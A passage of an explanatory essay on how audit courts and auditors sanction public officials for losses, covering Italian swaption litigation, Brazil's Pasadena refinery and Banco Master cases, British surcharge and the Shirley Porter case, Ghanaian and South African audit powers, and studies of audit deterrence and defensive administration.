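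The Court of Cassation disagreed on this point in February 2021. It confirmed that the Corte could not judge the bank but reopened the claim against the officials. It held that the Corte could not review the decision to use derivatives to manage the debt, but could review how the officials had carried out that decision, including the terms they had accepted in particular contracts. It is unclear whether any judge has since ruled on the officials' conduct.

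The distinction between a choice and how an official carries it out works well for the closing clause. A judge can ask why nobody dealt with a limit that the Treasury had exceeded for years, without taking a view on whether Italy should use swaps. The distinction works less well for the swaption, because a derivative is little more than its terms. A judge who finds that 4.9% for thirty years was too high a rate to accept for a fee of €47 million has nearly decided that the Treasury should not have sold the option.

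The ruling had critics on both sides. Giovanna Colombini's editorial in *Bilancio Comunità Persona* finds the reasoning on the bank unconvincing, since officials can now be liable for contracts while the bank's managers are not. Garofalo (2023) cites an article from the other side, by Bontempi, whose title refers to encouraging "defensive administration". A debt manager who expects judges to examine the terms of every contract may well sign fewer of them, even when they would save money.

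### The Pasadena refinery

In 2006 Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, bought half of a refinery in Pasadena, Texas, from the Belgian group Astra. The contract required Petrobras to buy the other half if the partners fell out, which they did. Petrobras paid about US$1.2 billion in all, according to The Citizen's *Petrobras execs get huge fine in refinery buy case*.

Petrobras had valued the refinery by discounted cash flow, which means forecasting the cash a business will earn each year, reducing the later amounts because money received later is worth less, and adding them up. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. For example, US$100 million expected in ten years' time is worth about US$39 million today at a discount rate of 10%, but US$46 million at 8%.

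The partners agreed on US$189 million for the first half, subject to adjustments. Petrobras paid US$30 million in advance, and a ruling of the Tribunal de Contas da União lists what it paid at the closing on 31 August 2006:

| Item | US$ million |
|---|---|
| Balance of the agreed price | 159.0 |
| Adjustments for the refinery | 37.1 |
| Stocks and money owed by customers | 66.8 |
| Derivatives at market value | 8.0 |
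| Deduction for Astra's own taxes and bonuses | −39.7 |
| Reimbursement connected with Cemex | 0.2 |
| Total | 231.4 |

Press reports usually give US$360 million for the first half, a figure that presumably includes later payments.

On 23 July 2014 the Tribunal turned a complaint by one of its prosecutors into a special rendering of accounts. It summoned the people named to pay or present a defence within fifteen days, and froze their assets for a year. They included José Sergio Gabrielli, the former president of Petrobras, and two former directors, Nestor Cerveró and Paulo Roberto Costa. The news site Congresso em Foco wrongly described the summons as an order to return US$792.3 million, including US$580.4 million from members of the executive board. The Tribunal left out the board of directors, which Dilma Rousseff had chaired before she became president of Brazil.

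The US$580.4 million apparently came from comparing what Petrobras had paid with what the consultant Muse Stancil thought the refinery was worth in its existing condition. Petrobras had valued it as it would be after an expensive upgrade. Both valuations dated from before the purchase, so under this method the executives were not blamed for the 2008 financial crisis or later changes in the oil market. However, the method assumed that a careful buyer would have used the consultant's lower value.

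The deduction of US$39.7 million in the table led to a separate claim. The company that Petrobras bought into had inherited tax debts and bonuses from other parts of the Astra group, so Astra owed Petrobras a discount. The Tribunal accused three managers of later giving up this discount for no reason. It eventually rejected the claim and lifted the related asset freeze, although it found other irregularities that might have caused losses. The claim had looked like the simplest part of the case, because the contract stated the sum and nobody had to value a refinery.

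The Tribunal also had trouble deciding whom to accuse. Its staff noticed that some of the people it had summoned were not managers at Petrobras at the relevant time, and it corrected the names in February 2015. According to Congresso em Foco's *TCU rejeita bloqueio de bens de Graça Foster*, the Tribunal then held 14 people responsible and froze the assets of ten. It voted five to three against freezing the assets of Graça Foster, another former president of the company.

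In August 2017 the Tribunal ordered Gabrielli and Cerveró to pay more than US$80 million, apparently over the attempt to buy the second half. It had excluded Rousseff and other former board members in 2014, but later in 2017 it froze their assets over the US$580 million loss, as reported in PYMNTS's *Brazil Court Freezes Ex-Leader Rousseff's Assets Over Petrobas Deal*.

The board's defence depended on what it had known. Rousseff said in 2014 that the summary the directors received before approving the purchase omitted the clause about buying the other half. Cerveró and a former senator claimed in plea agreements that she had known about the deal's problems. The Tribunal's analysts nevertheless found no irregular management by the board, according to Congresso em Foco's *Técnicos do TCU isentam conselho da Petrobras presidido por Dilma por prejuízo*.

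The main case was on the Tribunal's agenda in April 2021, and Mayer Brown's *Anticorrupção e Compliance* (2021) lists former executives and former board member Antonio Palocci among the defendants. The Tribunal appears to have cleared Rousseff and the rest of the board and held several former executives liable. In June 2025, almost nineteen years after the purchase, Supreme Court justice Kassio Nunes Marques cancelled the fine on Gabrielli over the second half, although he acknowledged documents showing that Gabrielli had taken part in the negotiations (Ground News' *Nunes Marques Cancels the Condemnation of the TCU Against Former President*).

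### Banco Master

In the Banco Master case, the Tribunal examined a regulator's decision rather than an investor's. On 18 November 2025, Brazil's central bank put Banco Master, a private bank, into liquidation, citing insolvency and serious breaches of banking rules. Police arrested the bank's owner, Daniel Vorcaro, the same day over an alleged scheme to issue and trade false credit securities.

Lucas Rocha Furtado, of the Ministério Público junto ao TCU, the prosecution service attached to the Tribunal, filed a complaint the same day. He asked whether negligent supervision had contributed to the collapse, and thought it plausible that earlier and firmer action would have avoided or reduced the damage. He based his suspicion mainly on the size of the failure and the alleged fraud, and did not identify a warning that the central bank had ignored.

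The member in charge of the case, Jhonatan de Jesus, first demanded explanations from the central bank. It replied that the liquidation had been the unavoidable end of a long supervisory process. On 5 January 2026 he ordered an urgent inspection at the central bank's offices, because the reply gave dates and reasons but not the documents behind them. The prosecutor had asked whether the central bank had acted too late. In the order, de Jesus also asked whether it had acted too harshly and neglected milder options, such as a sale of the bank.

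The inspection order of the Tribunal de Contas da União sets out unusually clearly what an audit court may review. De Jesus wrote that the Tribunal could not replace the central bank's judgment on how to supervise a bank with its own, or impose a different solution. It could examine whether the central bank had followed the law, given reasons, acted proportionately and consistently, and documented that it had considered the alternatives.

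The inspectors were to collect successive drafts, legal opinions, minutes and any internal objections from 2019 to 2025. De Jesus wanted to know how supervisors had responded when Banco Master grew quickly by offering savers unusually high interest. He also asked for records of a video conference on 17 November, the day before the liquidation, and of the last-minute proposals to rescue the bank. The central bank said the proposals had come without enough documents to assess them.

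He left open the possibility of a freezing order to limit sales of the bank's assets, since the sales would be hard to reverse if the Tribunal later found fault with the liquidation. But he recognised that a broad freeze could harm creditors, depositors and the fund that insures deposits up to R$250,000 per customer. He therefore postponed the decision until the inspectors had gathered evidence.

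The central bank appealed against the inspection. In February 2026 the Tribunal's technical staff found no failings in the bank's conduct, and in March the Tribunal suspended the case. On 15 October the Tribunal made its approval of the bank's accounts conditional, and on 20 October it approved them. The Tribunal does not seem to have frozen any asset sales.

De Jesus worded his test narrowly, but "proportionate" leaves room for a judge's own opinion. To decide whether liquidation was too harsh, a judge has to estimate what would have happened under a milder measure, which is close to remaking the regulator's decision. His threat to freeze asset sales also went further than his test, because a freeze would have affected the liquidation immediately, before the Tribunal had found any procedural fault.

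### How hindsight enters

Judges are least affected by hindsight when they compare a decision with a clear rule that existed at the time. If the law forbids councils from selling swaptions, a judge can find a breach without knowing what interest rates did next. The outcome still influences who is taken to court. Suppose two councils sign the same forbidden contract, and one gains €5 million while the other loses the same amount. Both have broken the rule, but a prosecutor can claim compensation only from the officials of the council that lost money.

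A vague rule gives decision-makers much less protection from hindsight. The Tribunal based its US$39.7 million claim partly on the "principle of economy and prudence", and after a loss almost any decision can look imprudent. French judges consider the outcome more openly, since they can treat a large loss as evidence that a fault was serious.

Procedural tests are fairly reliable when they concern a definite step. In another Petrobras case, the Tribunal de Contas da União reviewed a project to contract 28 drilling rigs. The company had changed its strategy without prior approval from its executive board and awarded all the rigs to a newly created firm without examining the risks. Those facts would have been the same if the project had succeeded. But judges often have to decide whether an analysis was thorough enough, and once a risk has caused a disaster, it seems obvious that someone should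 have studied it. Procedure can also protect bad decisions, because a manager can commission reports and hold meetings and still make a reckless investment.

Hindsight distorts the question of what officials should have known more than it distorts the other tests. The question is meant to protect them from blame for events they couldn't foresee, but a judge answering it already knows what happened. Accioly (2025), a director of Brazil's securities regulator, describes a charge that Petrobras directors should have stopped a different refinery project sooner. They had kept changing the plans in response to new oil discoveries, the 2008 crisis and shifting prices, and cancelled the project in January 2015, with a write-down of about US$1.28 billion. Every abandoned project looks as if its managers should have stopped it sooner, because the later spending turned out to be wasted.

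Judges can reduce the distortion by relying on documents from before the loss and on facts that needed no forecast. By that standard, the strongest parts of the Italian prosecutor's case were the exceeded credit limit and the lopsided terms of the swaptions, because the officials could have seen both when they signed or soon after. An argument that they should have predicted the fall in interest rates would have been much weaker.

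Losing trades might be easier to judge if an AI fund manager made them. If its operator stored the exact data it received before each trade, judges could see what information it had and perhaps rerun the system on the same data, which they can't do with a past meeting of human managers. They would still have to decide whether a careful manager would have made the trade.

Even if judges assess the fault fairly, hindsight can affect the amount they order an official to repay. Blitz Quotidiano's *Derivati, Corte Conti convoca Morgan Stanley e ex Tesoro* reported the prosecutor's claim that one deal had earned the bank €1.3 billion for a fee of €47 million, the same as for the 2004 swaption. But the value of such a swap changes every day. Euribor fell below zero in 2015 and was around 4% in 2023, so if the Treasury had kept the contract, a court would have calculated a very different loss in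 2015 than in 2023.

The prosecutor also compared the swap with the one the Treasury could have signed at market rates if it had never sold the option. This comparison depended less on later events. If the market rate was 4% when the bank used its option, the Treasury was overpaying by 0.9% of €3 billion, or €27 million a year, whatever Euribor did afterwards.

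## Sanctions in British-style audit in Britain, Ghana and South Africa

The National Audit Office cannot punish anyone, but other auditors in the British tradition have had that power for long periods. In 1844 Parliament let the district auditors who checked spending on the poor disallow an unlawful payment and surcharge the person responsible (order them to repay it). Auditors of English and Welsh councils kept versions of this power until Parliament abolished it in 2000. Ghana put a similar power in its 1992 constitution, and South Africa created a new kind of sanction in 2018.

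### How auditors surcharged councillors

The last British version gave auditors two ways to recover money. If a council's payment looked unlawful, the auditor could ask a court to declare it so, and the court could order whoever had authorised it to repay the money. If somebody's "wilful misconduct" had caused a loss, the auditor had to certify the amount without waiting for a court, and the person then owed it to the council. If several people were responsible, each owed the whole sum. A councillor who owed more than £2,000 was also disqualified from office. Any local voter could object to the accounts, and the auditor had to consider the objection.

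Negligence was enough for a surcharge under the laws of 1875 and 1933, but an Act of 1972 required wilful misconduct, according to *Magill v Porter* (2001). The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that case, the best-known on surcharge. Judges defined wilful misconduct as knowingly doing wrong, or acting with "reckless indifference as to whether it is wrong or not". Councillors could therefore no longer be surcharged for mere carelessness, whereas Italian officials can still owe money for gross negligence.

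Some of the misconduct was openly political. In 1985 an auditor surcharged nearly fifty Liverpool councillors a total of about £106,000 because they had delayed setting the local tax in a dispute with the government over council funding.

### Homes for votes in Westminster

The Conservatives' majority on Westminster council, in central London, fell from 26 seats to 4 at the 1986 election. The council's leader, Shirley Porter, and her deputy, David Weeks, wanted more Conservative voters in eight marginal wards before the next election, in 1990. The council already sold some of its flats when tenants moved out. Porter's group believed owner-occupiers were more likely to vote Conservative, so it planned to sell 250 flats a year in those wards.

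In May 1987 a barrister advised officials that the council could not lawfully sell that many homes in the marginal wards alone. Porter's group then planned 500 sales a year across the whole city, so that the eight marginal wards would still provide their target of 250. In July the housing committee listed 74% of the eligible homes in those wards for sale, compared with 28% elsewhere.

Local voters, including an opposition councillor, objected to the accounts in 1989. John Magill, the council's auditor, interviewed witnesses for about three years and then held a 32-day hearing. The case took almost seventeen years from the committee's vote to the final payment:

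| Date | Event | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| July 1987 | The housing committee approves the sales | |
| July 1989 | Voters object to the accounts | |
| January 1994 | Magill publishes provisional findings | |
| May 1996 | Magill surcharges six people | £31.7 million |
| December 1997 | The High Court upholds the surcharge on Porter and Weeks | £26.4 million |
| April 1999 | The Court of Appeal cancels it | Nothing |
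| December 2001 | The House of Lords restores it | About £33 million with interest and costs |
| April 2004 | Porter settles with the council | £12.3 million |

The High Court cleared three of the others because it was not satisfied that they had knowingly or recklessly done wrong. One of them, the chairman of the housing committee, knew that the sales were meant to win votes, but the judges accepted that he sincerely favoured home ownership and believed that this made his conduct lawful. Porter and Weeks had gained no money for themselves, but Lord Bingham, the senior judge in the House of Lords, called the scheme "a deliberate, blatant and dishonest misuse of public power".

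The judges disagreed about how much the council had lost by selling the homes at a discount. Magill counted the gap between the discounted prices and the market value of the homes when empty, about £15.5 million in all. One appeal judge would have removed this item, because he compared the price with the much lower value of the same home with a council tenant in it. If a flat was worth £100,000 empty and £40,000 with a tenant, and the council sold it for £60,000, Magill's method gave a loss of £40,000 and the judge's gave none. The House of Lords agreed with Magill, because the council would have had to pay the full market price to replace what it had sold.

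### Collecting from Shirley Porter

The council could not enforce the debt until the House of Lords ruled. Its lawyers advised that freezing Porter's assets earlier would require persuading the courts to change the law, and that the council might have to compensate her if she won her appeal. By the late 1990s she seems to have moved most of her remaining wealth to her husband or offshore trusts, according to the Audit Commission's *Public Interest Report* (2007), by Les Kidner, a later auditor of the council. In January 2002 she declared assets of £300,000.

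Investigators, informants and court orders against Porter's financial advisers eventually led the council to trusts in Guernsey. By 2004 it was claiming about £44 million, including interest, costs and some additional claims, and it settled for £12.3 million, or 28% of the total. Kidner thought the settlement reasonable. A former adviser had valued Porter's wealth at about £20 million, but about £8 million of that had gone into trusts too early for the council to reach it.

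The council spent about £1.6 million recovering the money. Magill's original investigation had cost it about £3 million more, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2002), the record of parliamentary debates. These costs left the council with less than £8 million of the settlement. The Audit Commission, which appointed councils' auditors, had paid for Magill's side of the court cases.

Brazil's Tribunal dealt with this problem in the Pasadena case by freezing the Petrobras managers' assets at the start. A similar freeze might have recovered much more from Porter, but it would also have blocked access to the money of the people the High Court cleared.

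### Why Parliament abolished surcharge

In July 1997, while the Westminster appeals were under way, the Committee on Standards in Public Life, chaired by the judge Lord Nolan, recommended ending surcharge. Accountancy Age's *Nolan scraps town hall surcharging* (1997) reported two of the committee's reasons. Surcharge applied only to misconduct that cost a council money, so serious misconduct that cost nothing went unpunished. Surcharge also singled out councillors.

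The Independent's *Nolan plan to jail councillors for corruption* noted that ministers, members of Parliament and the boards of national public bodies faced no such penalty. A source on the committee told the newspaper that it was unfair for a junior town hall official to owe huge sums when a well-paid MP would not.

Another difficulty was that the auditor held so many roles. Magill investigated, decided that there was a case to answer, ruled on it, calculated the loss and then defended his ruling in court. In 1994 he announced his provisional findings at a press conference, with a security guard beside the stack of files on his desk. The High Court criticised this as posturing but did not find him biased. It doubted that an auditor with so many roles could meet the European standard of an independent and impartial tribunal. The House of Lords later held that the right to a complete rehearing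 in court solved the problem, but by then Parliament had already voted for abolition.

The complaint that surcharge did not punish misconduct that caused no financial loss applies to every system based on compensation, including Italy's and Brazil's. It is a reason to add other penalties rather than to abolish surcharge. The complaint that councillors were liable while ministers were not was stronger. Parliament could have met it by making ministers liable too, but it chose to end councillors' liability.

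The Local Government Act 2000 repealed surcharge for England and Wales. Nolan had proposed a new criminal offence of misuse of public office to replace it, but the Act did not create one. Instead, a Standards Board investigated complaints about English councillors until the Localism Act 2011 abolished it.

### What local auditors can still do

The 2000 Act also ended auditors' power to issue prohibition orders, which could stop a council from carrying out an unlawful decision. The *Local Government Act 2000 Explanatory Notes* (2000) describe their replacement, the advisory notice, as a way for an auditor to get a court's view on what a council proposes to do. The annotated *Local Government Act 2000* (2000) records that the Local Audit and Accountability Act 2014 repealed the advisory notice provision from April 2015, but the 2014 Act contains its own version for England.

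An English council that receives an advisory notice must give the auditor up to 21 days' warning before it goes ahead with the action in question, and the auditor can use that time to apply to the courts. The auditor can also ask a court to declare an item in the accounts unlawful or to review a council's decision, but the court can no longer order the responsible official to repay the money.

Council auditors more often use publicity. They can issue a public interest report on a serious matter at any time, as Kidner did over the Westminster settlement. They can also make statutory recommendations, which the council must consider at a public meeting within a month and answer in writing. *After the backstop*, a report by Grant Thornton, one of the main firms that audit councils, counts five public interest reports by the firm in recent years and more than 25 sets of statutory recommendations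 in four years. Council auditors now work much like the National Audit Office, except that they can go to court.

### Ghana's duty to surcharge

Ghana's 1992 constitution lets the Auditor-General disallow any spending that is contrary to law and surcharge whoever authorised it. The Auditor-General can also surcharge anyone whose "negligence or misconduct" has caused a loss, so an official can owe the money for ordinary carelessness. Britain had replaced that phrase with wilful misconduct in 1972. Officials in Ghana can appeal against a surcharge to the High Court.

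For more than twenty years Auditors-General made little use of the power. They reported irregularities to Parliament every year, and the people responsible usually kept the money. OccupyGhana, a campaign group, went to the Supreme Court, which ruled in June 2017 that the Auditor-General had to disallow and surcharge when the law had been broken. The government had argued that the Auditor-General had a choice because the constitution uses the word "may". The court also ordered the Attorney-General to enforce the surcharges.

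Daniel Domelevo, then Ghana's Auditor-General, issued more than a hundred certificates and had collected about GH¢67 million by late 2018. He also surcharged a senior minister over a US$1 million payment to a consultancy, before the president sent Domelevo on leave in 2020.

Since then the power has mostly served a narrower purpose. MyJoyOnline's *GH¢57.2m unearned salaries recovered by Auditor-General, supervisors to be surcharged* (2026) reported what auditors had recovered from staff who were absent or whose existence nobody could confirm:

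| Period | Recovered (GH¢ million) |
|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | 29.5 |
| 2025 | 20.4 |
| January to April 2026 | 7.3 |
| Total | 57.2 |

The auditors compare the payroll with attendance records and ask people to refund pay they did not earn. If someone refuses, the office can deduct the money from future payments or go to court. Johnson Akuamoah Asiedu, the Auditor-General at the time, warned that supervisors who knowingly certified absent staff would have to pay too, but the recoveries he announced came from the staff. These recoveries are more like correcting an overpayment than punishing an official who misused public money.

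A further GH¢280.5 million in surcharges was outstanding in February 2026, according to MyJoyOnline's *Auditor-General vows tough surcharges, unveils tracker, AI audits* (2026). If that figure and the GH¢57.2 million come from the same set of surcharges, the office has collected about a sixth of what it ordered. Pamela Graham, the new Auditor-General, promised to use the power fully. People will have 14 days to respond to a notice before she issues a certificate, and then 60 days to appeal.

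Surcharge accounts for a tiny part of the money that Ghana's audits recover. The news report *Revealed* (2026) put recoveries from audit recommendations at GH¢18 billion over four years, about 300 times the GH¢57.2 million recovered through surcharge. But Ghana still follows only 41.8% of audit recommendations, compared with 65% in Rwanda.

Davis Ansah Opoku, vice-chairman of parliament's Public Accounts Committee, described the same gap. He said auditors had identified GH¢38.99 billion for recovery between 2020 and 2023 and the state had recovered GH¢12.72 billion, about a third (MyJoyOnline's *GH¢38.99bn flagged by Auditor-General, but only GH¢12.72bn recovered*). "Discovery is not our weakness", he said, and blamed poor follow-through.

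Naming individuals, unlike criticising a ministry in general, also risks accusing the wrong person. In a payroll report dated November 2025, the auditors attributed almost GH¢428 million in unearned salaries to one public servant, Frank Oliver Kpodo. The sum belonged to 3,476 unaccounted staff under the Ministry of Education. MyJoyOnline's *Auditor-General retracts error that linked Frank Oliver Kpodo to GH¢427m payroll scandal* (2026) reported that the office blamed a "transpositional error" and apologised in April 2026. Graham's 14-day notice should catch such an error before a surcharge, but it does not protect people named in an ordinary report.

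### South Africa's four steps

South Africa's Auditor-General could do little more than report until the Public Audit Amendment Act of 2018 took effect in April 2019. The Act introduced the "material irregularity". According to slides published by CESA (2026), the association of South African consulting engineers, this means fraud, theft, a breach of the law or a breach of fiduciary duty that auditors find during an audit. It must have caused, or be likely to cause, a material financial loss, the loss or misuse of a material public resource, or substantial harm to a public body or the public.

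Suppose a provincial health department pays R40 million for hospital beds that never arrive. The auditors deal with the department's accounting officer, the top official, who has the same title as in Britain and similar duties:

1. **Notice.** The auditors notify the accounting officer, who has 20 working days to explain what the department is doing about the loss. If it is already suing the supplier and investigating the staff involved, the auditors only check its progress.
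2. **Recommendation.** If the response is inadequate, the auditors put recommendations in the audit report, with a deadline. They can also refer the case to the police or another investigating body.
3. **Remedial action.** If the accounting officer ignores the recommendations, the Auditor-General issues a binding order, for example to calculate the loss and recover it from the people responsible.
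4. **Certificate of debt.** If the accounting officer disobeys the order and the state has lost money, the Auditor-General can require the accounting officer to repay the sum personally. The accounting officer can first argue against the certificate in writing and before an advisory committee.

The accounting officer can end the process at any of the first three steps by dealing with the problem. Under the old British surcharge, a councillor's misconduct created the debt, and later regret did not cancel it. In South Africa, an official who approved a bad contract by mistake pays nothing under this process if the department properly tries to recover the loss.

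This design avoids some of the difficulties that Italian and Brazilian judges have with losses. The Auditor-General has to show that the accounting officer received an order and did not carry it out. She does not have to prove that the officer was careless when the department ordered the beds, or guess what a careful manager would have known at the time. The design should also cause less fear of signing, because an honest mistake does not by itself create a debt, though failing to act on a notice can. An accounting officer could be answerable in the same way for ignoring an auditor's warning about an AI fund manager's losing trade, even if the officer did not choose the trade.

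The accounting officer who receives the certificate may not have caused the loss, and may have taken the job years afterwards. Whoever caused it pays only if the department pursues them. An accounting officer can also do just enough at each step to avoid the next one, so the auditors have to judge whether a response is serious.

A municipal contract shows that a loss can continue for years. In 2018 Matjhabeng, a municipality in the Free State, hired a consultant for two years to find and collect unpaid revenue, for a percentage of what it brought in. The municipality extended the contract month by month until February 2025. The auditors found that it had paid the consultant R253.6 million for revenue that came from existing government property valuations, not from the firm's work (Mail & Guardian's *Mathjabeng in financial freefall* (2026)). The Auditor-General's report treated this as a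 material irregularity, but it was dated February 2026, after the municipality had paid.

### Notices, money and certificates

Parliament's committee on the Auditor-General heard that by 2025 the auditors had identified 738 material irregularities and referred 99 of them to other bodies (Maqhina, in *Auditor-General refers 40 irregularities for investigation*). In one case, outsiders had taken money from the Madibeng municipality's bank account through unauthorised debit orders. The municipality introduced monthly checks to detect such orders and asked the banks to reverse the payments (Business Report, 2025). The case went to prosecutors in July 2025 (Business Report, 2025).

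The state had recovered less than half of the R3.47 billion in losses that a headline on the legal news site Mondaq described as recovered. The article, which summarises an earlier annual report covering 626 irregularities, gives R1.55 billion as recovered and another R1.14 billion as being recovered. The remaining R0.8 billion or so is presumably loss that the auditors say they prevented.

The most recent figures cover national and provincial government only. In March 2026 the Auditor-General, Tsakani Maluleke, reported on 161 material irregularities with an estimated loss of R9.1 billion. They included payments for goods that never arrived, uncollected revenue and penalties for late payment (Sowetan's *AG warns of ‘minimal progress’ in audit outcomes* (2026)). The process had prevented or recovered losses of R2.41 billion, according to SAnews' *Government urged to strengthen accountability*.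 Two years earlier the comparable total was R1.85 billion, with another R700 million expected (Business Day's *AG identifies material irregularities in government finances* (2024)). If both totals are cumulative, the state has gained about R560 million in two years, though it is not known how much of that departments would have recovered without the notices.

Cases referred to other bodies have brought in much less money. The Special Investigating Unit, which recovers public money through the courts, needs a proclamation from the president before it can investigate. Polity's *Committee on Auditor-General calls for faster recovery of public funds* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the auditors had referred 32 irregularities to the unit, which had finished eight investigations and recovered a little over R6.3 million.

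The Auditor-General does not appear to have issued any certificates of debt in the first five years of the new powers, and there is little sign that she has used them much since. Supporters can reasonably argue that a working system would produce few certificates, since each one means that every earlier step has failed. That explains the cases in which officials recovered the money after a notice, but not the defence department, where auditors told MPs in 2026 that nobody had taken appropriate action on five of seven irregularities (The Citizen's *Defence entities take years to address stagnant R25 billion financial waste*). If officials can ignore notices for years without receiving a certificate, the threat of one will lose its force.

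The process also seems to have done little to improve financial management overall. Of 417 national and provincial bodies audited for 2024-25, only 151 had a clean audit, and they managed 12% of the spending. Maluleke saw "no noticeable shift towards better performance", according to The Citizen's *AG states 88% of government expenditure under control of mismanaged departments*. A notice can make a department recover money from a bad contract, but it does not give the department the competent staff it needs to manage contracts well.

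## What sanctions change

Sanctions can deter officials from stealing or wasting public money, but they can also deter honest officials from taking lawful decisions that the public needs. Cafagno (2019), in *Considerazioni sulla funzione deterrente della responsabilità amministrativa*, argues that a study of deterrence has to look at both effects. *Burocrazia difensiva* (2021) finds that a worry about deterring honest officials motivated a clause of the French constitution of 1799, under which nobody could prosecute a government agent below the rank of minister for official acts unless the Conseil d'État agreed.

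Economists have measured the effects of audits on corruption fairly well, but they know much less about the effects of the fines and repayment orders that courts of accounts impose.

### Comparing countries

One test is whether countries with a court of accounts are less corrupt or better governed. Blume and Voigt (2011), in *Does organizational design of supreme audit institutions matter?*, made the first such comparison, using up to 40 countries. They tested whether fiscal policy, productivity, government effectiveness and corruption were linked to how independent each audit body was, what it could audit, how its findings fared in practice and which model it followed. The only clear link was that perceived corruption was significantly higher in countries that used the court model.

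The study's information on the audit bodies was already old. An earlier version, Blume and Voigt's *Supreme Audit Institutions* (2007), drew on an INTOSAI survey from the early 1990s and a survey of budget practices from 2003.

Kontogeorga and Papapanagiotou (2022), in *Auditing ethics and corruption*, repeated the comparison for OECD countries from 2015 to 2019. They sorted the audit bodies into a court group and an "Anglo-Saxon" group and used several corruption indexes, because researchers disagree on how to measure corruption. The Anglo-Saxon group did better on every index, and the differences were statistically significant. The researchers nevertheless concluded that no single model is necessarily the best for fighting corruption.

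Neither study shows that courts of accounts cause corruption. Most countries inherited their audit body from an empire or copied it from a neighbour, and the same history shaped their legal system, their wealth and how far citizens trust the state. A comparison of New Zealand with Greece therefore mixes the effect of the audit body with the effects of their other differences. Kontogeorga and Papapanagiotou themselves link the court model to presidential government and the Anglo-Saxon model to parliamentary government, though the match is loose, since Italy has a parliamentary government and a court of accounts.

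Researchers usually deal with this problem by comparing countries that are alike in other ways, such as two rich common-law countries with different audit bodies. Among 40 or fewer countries, there are almost no such pairs. Researchers also can't compare a country before and after it changes its audit model, because countries hardly ever do, so five years of OECD data mostly repeat the same comparison five times.

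Causation could also run the other way, since a country with a lot of corruption has more reason to let its auditors punish people. A court that fines officials in public may also make citizens notice more corruption. The courts being compared differ widely in practice, and French judges have punished far fewer managers than Brazil's Tribunal. The comparisons don't support the claim that a court of accounts makes a country less corrupt, but they are too weak to refute it.

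### Brazil's audit lotteries

A lottery avoids these problems because chance decides who faces an audit. In 2003 Brazil's federal government created the Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU), its own control office, which began to pick municipalities in public draws held alongside the national lottery. After a draw, the CGU sends 10 to 15 auditors to the municipality for a week or two. They check how it spent federal money over the previous three or four years, inspect building works and visit schools and clinics. The CGU publishes the report online and sends it to the Tribunal, the prosecutors, the police, the local judges and the municipal council. By February 2015 the CGU had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities.

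In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) compared municipalities drawn in the same lottery, some of which the CGU was auditing for the first time and some of which it had audited before. Since both groups were drawn at random, an earlier audit should be the only systematic difference between them.

The CGU's auditors classify each irregularity they find. Badly completed documents or poorly stored medicines count as mismanagement. Rigging a tender counts as corruption, and so does a municipality's failure to serve school lunches it received money for.

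| Outcome | Effect of an earlier audit |
|---|---|
| Acts of corruption | 7.9% fewer |
| Acts of mismanagement | No detectable change |
| Police operations against corruption, or convictions of mayors | About 20% more likely |

The audits also affected municipalities that the CGU had not visited. Each audited neighbour was associated with 7.5% less corruption in municipalities with a local AM radio station, but made no difference in those without local media. Mayors apparently heard about the nearby audits and became more careful.

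The gain was modest. The average municipality received R$15 million a year in federal money, and the auditors' reports suggested that about 30% of it was lost to corruption. Reducing that loss by 7.9% saves about R$355,000 a year, which still leaves more than R$4 million lost. Avis and colleagues found no change in the types of fraud that auditors detected and no shift of spending towards less corrupt sectors, but they accept that they can't completely rule out that mayors learned to hide corruption better.

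### Legal punishment and publicity

An audit can discourage a corrupt mayor in several ways. Voters may read the report and throw him out, or the police may arrest him. To separate these effects, Avis and colleagues used Brazil's limit of two consecutive terms. A second-term mayor cannot run for re-election, so he has little to fear from voters, but he can still be prosecuted. If audits worked mainly through elections, they would have little effect on second-term mayors. The study found no significant difference in the effect of audits between first-term and second-term mayors.

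They then fitted a mathematical model of a mayor's choices to the data and switched off one influence at a time to estimate how much each contributed. They attributed about 72% of the reduction in corruption to legal consequences, 28% to mayors' fear of losing an election and less than 1% to voters replacing bad mayors with better ones.

The 72% covers every cost to the mayor other than lost votes, including damage to his reputation, so part of what the researchers call legal discipline comes from publicity. Other results suggest that prosecution matters. The increase in police operations and convictions came mostly from municipalities with their own judicial district, where legal action became about 35% more likely after an audit. The effect of publicity alone may also fade. Avis and colleagues discuss a study of Puerto Rico by Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, which found that audit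 reports published just before an election reduced corruption for a time, but that the effect weakened in later rounds.

The CGU is part of the executive and did not punish the mayors itself. Police, prosecutors and ordinary judges did, and the legal actions in the study do not include the Tribunal's fines or repayment orders. In this programme the CGU worked much like a report-only office whose reports reached active prosecutors. The study is therefore good evidence for passing audit findings to people who can prosecute, but it cannot show what happens when the auditors are also the judges.

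### The fear of signing

After the Bisagno river flooded Genoa, a losing bidder challenged the contract for works to prevent another flood. The administrative court refused to suspend the contract because the public interest in the works came first. The commissioner in charge could have carried on, but he risked having to repay the bidder's compensation himself if the court later ruled the award illegal. He waited for the final judgment, and the works stopped for about three years. Battini and Decarolis (2019), in *L'amministrazione si difende*, use the case to explain how liability can delay a decision that everybody wants.

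One case can't show how common such behaviour is, so researchers have asked officials. The results depend heavily on the question. SIVeMP Veneto's *Allarme dipendenti pubblici* reports an Italian survey in which 62% of 1,700 respondents, most of them public employees, saw bureaucracy as an "act of defence". The question was about opinions, so the answers reveal little about what the respondents do.

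In *Indagine sull'amministrazione difensiva*, Battini and Decarolis (2020) tried to measure behaviour more directly. In April 2020 they wrote to 1,443 Italian officials who run public contracts, and 538 answered. The questionnaire began with four imaginary situations and did not mention defensive behaviour until later. In one of them, a losing bidder had challenged an award and the official had to decide whether to wait for the final judgment, as the Genoa commissioner had done. In three of the situations, only 10% to 20% of respondents chose the defensive option. In the fourth, about 80% would have asked the anti-corruption authority for an opinion the law did not require, but the wording probably influenced them, because in that situation the finance ministry had recommended asking.

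When asked directly about defensive decisions, the same officials described a much bigger problem. They classed about 30% of their own decisions as defensive, and about half of the decisions made in their office. They may have overstated a problem that the press often discusses, or the scenarios may have missed the situations that worry them most. Officials who feared liability may also have been more willing to fill in the questionnaire.

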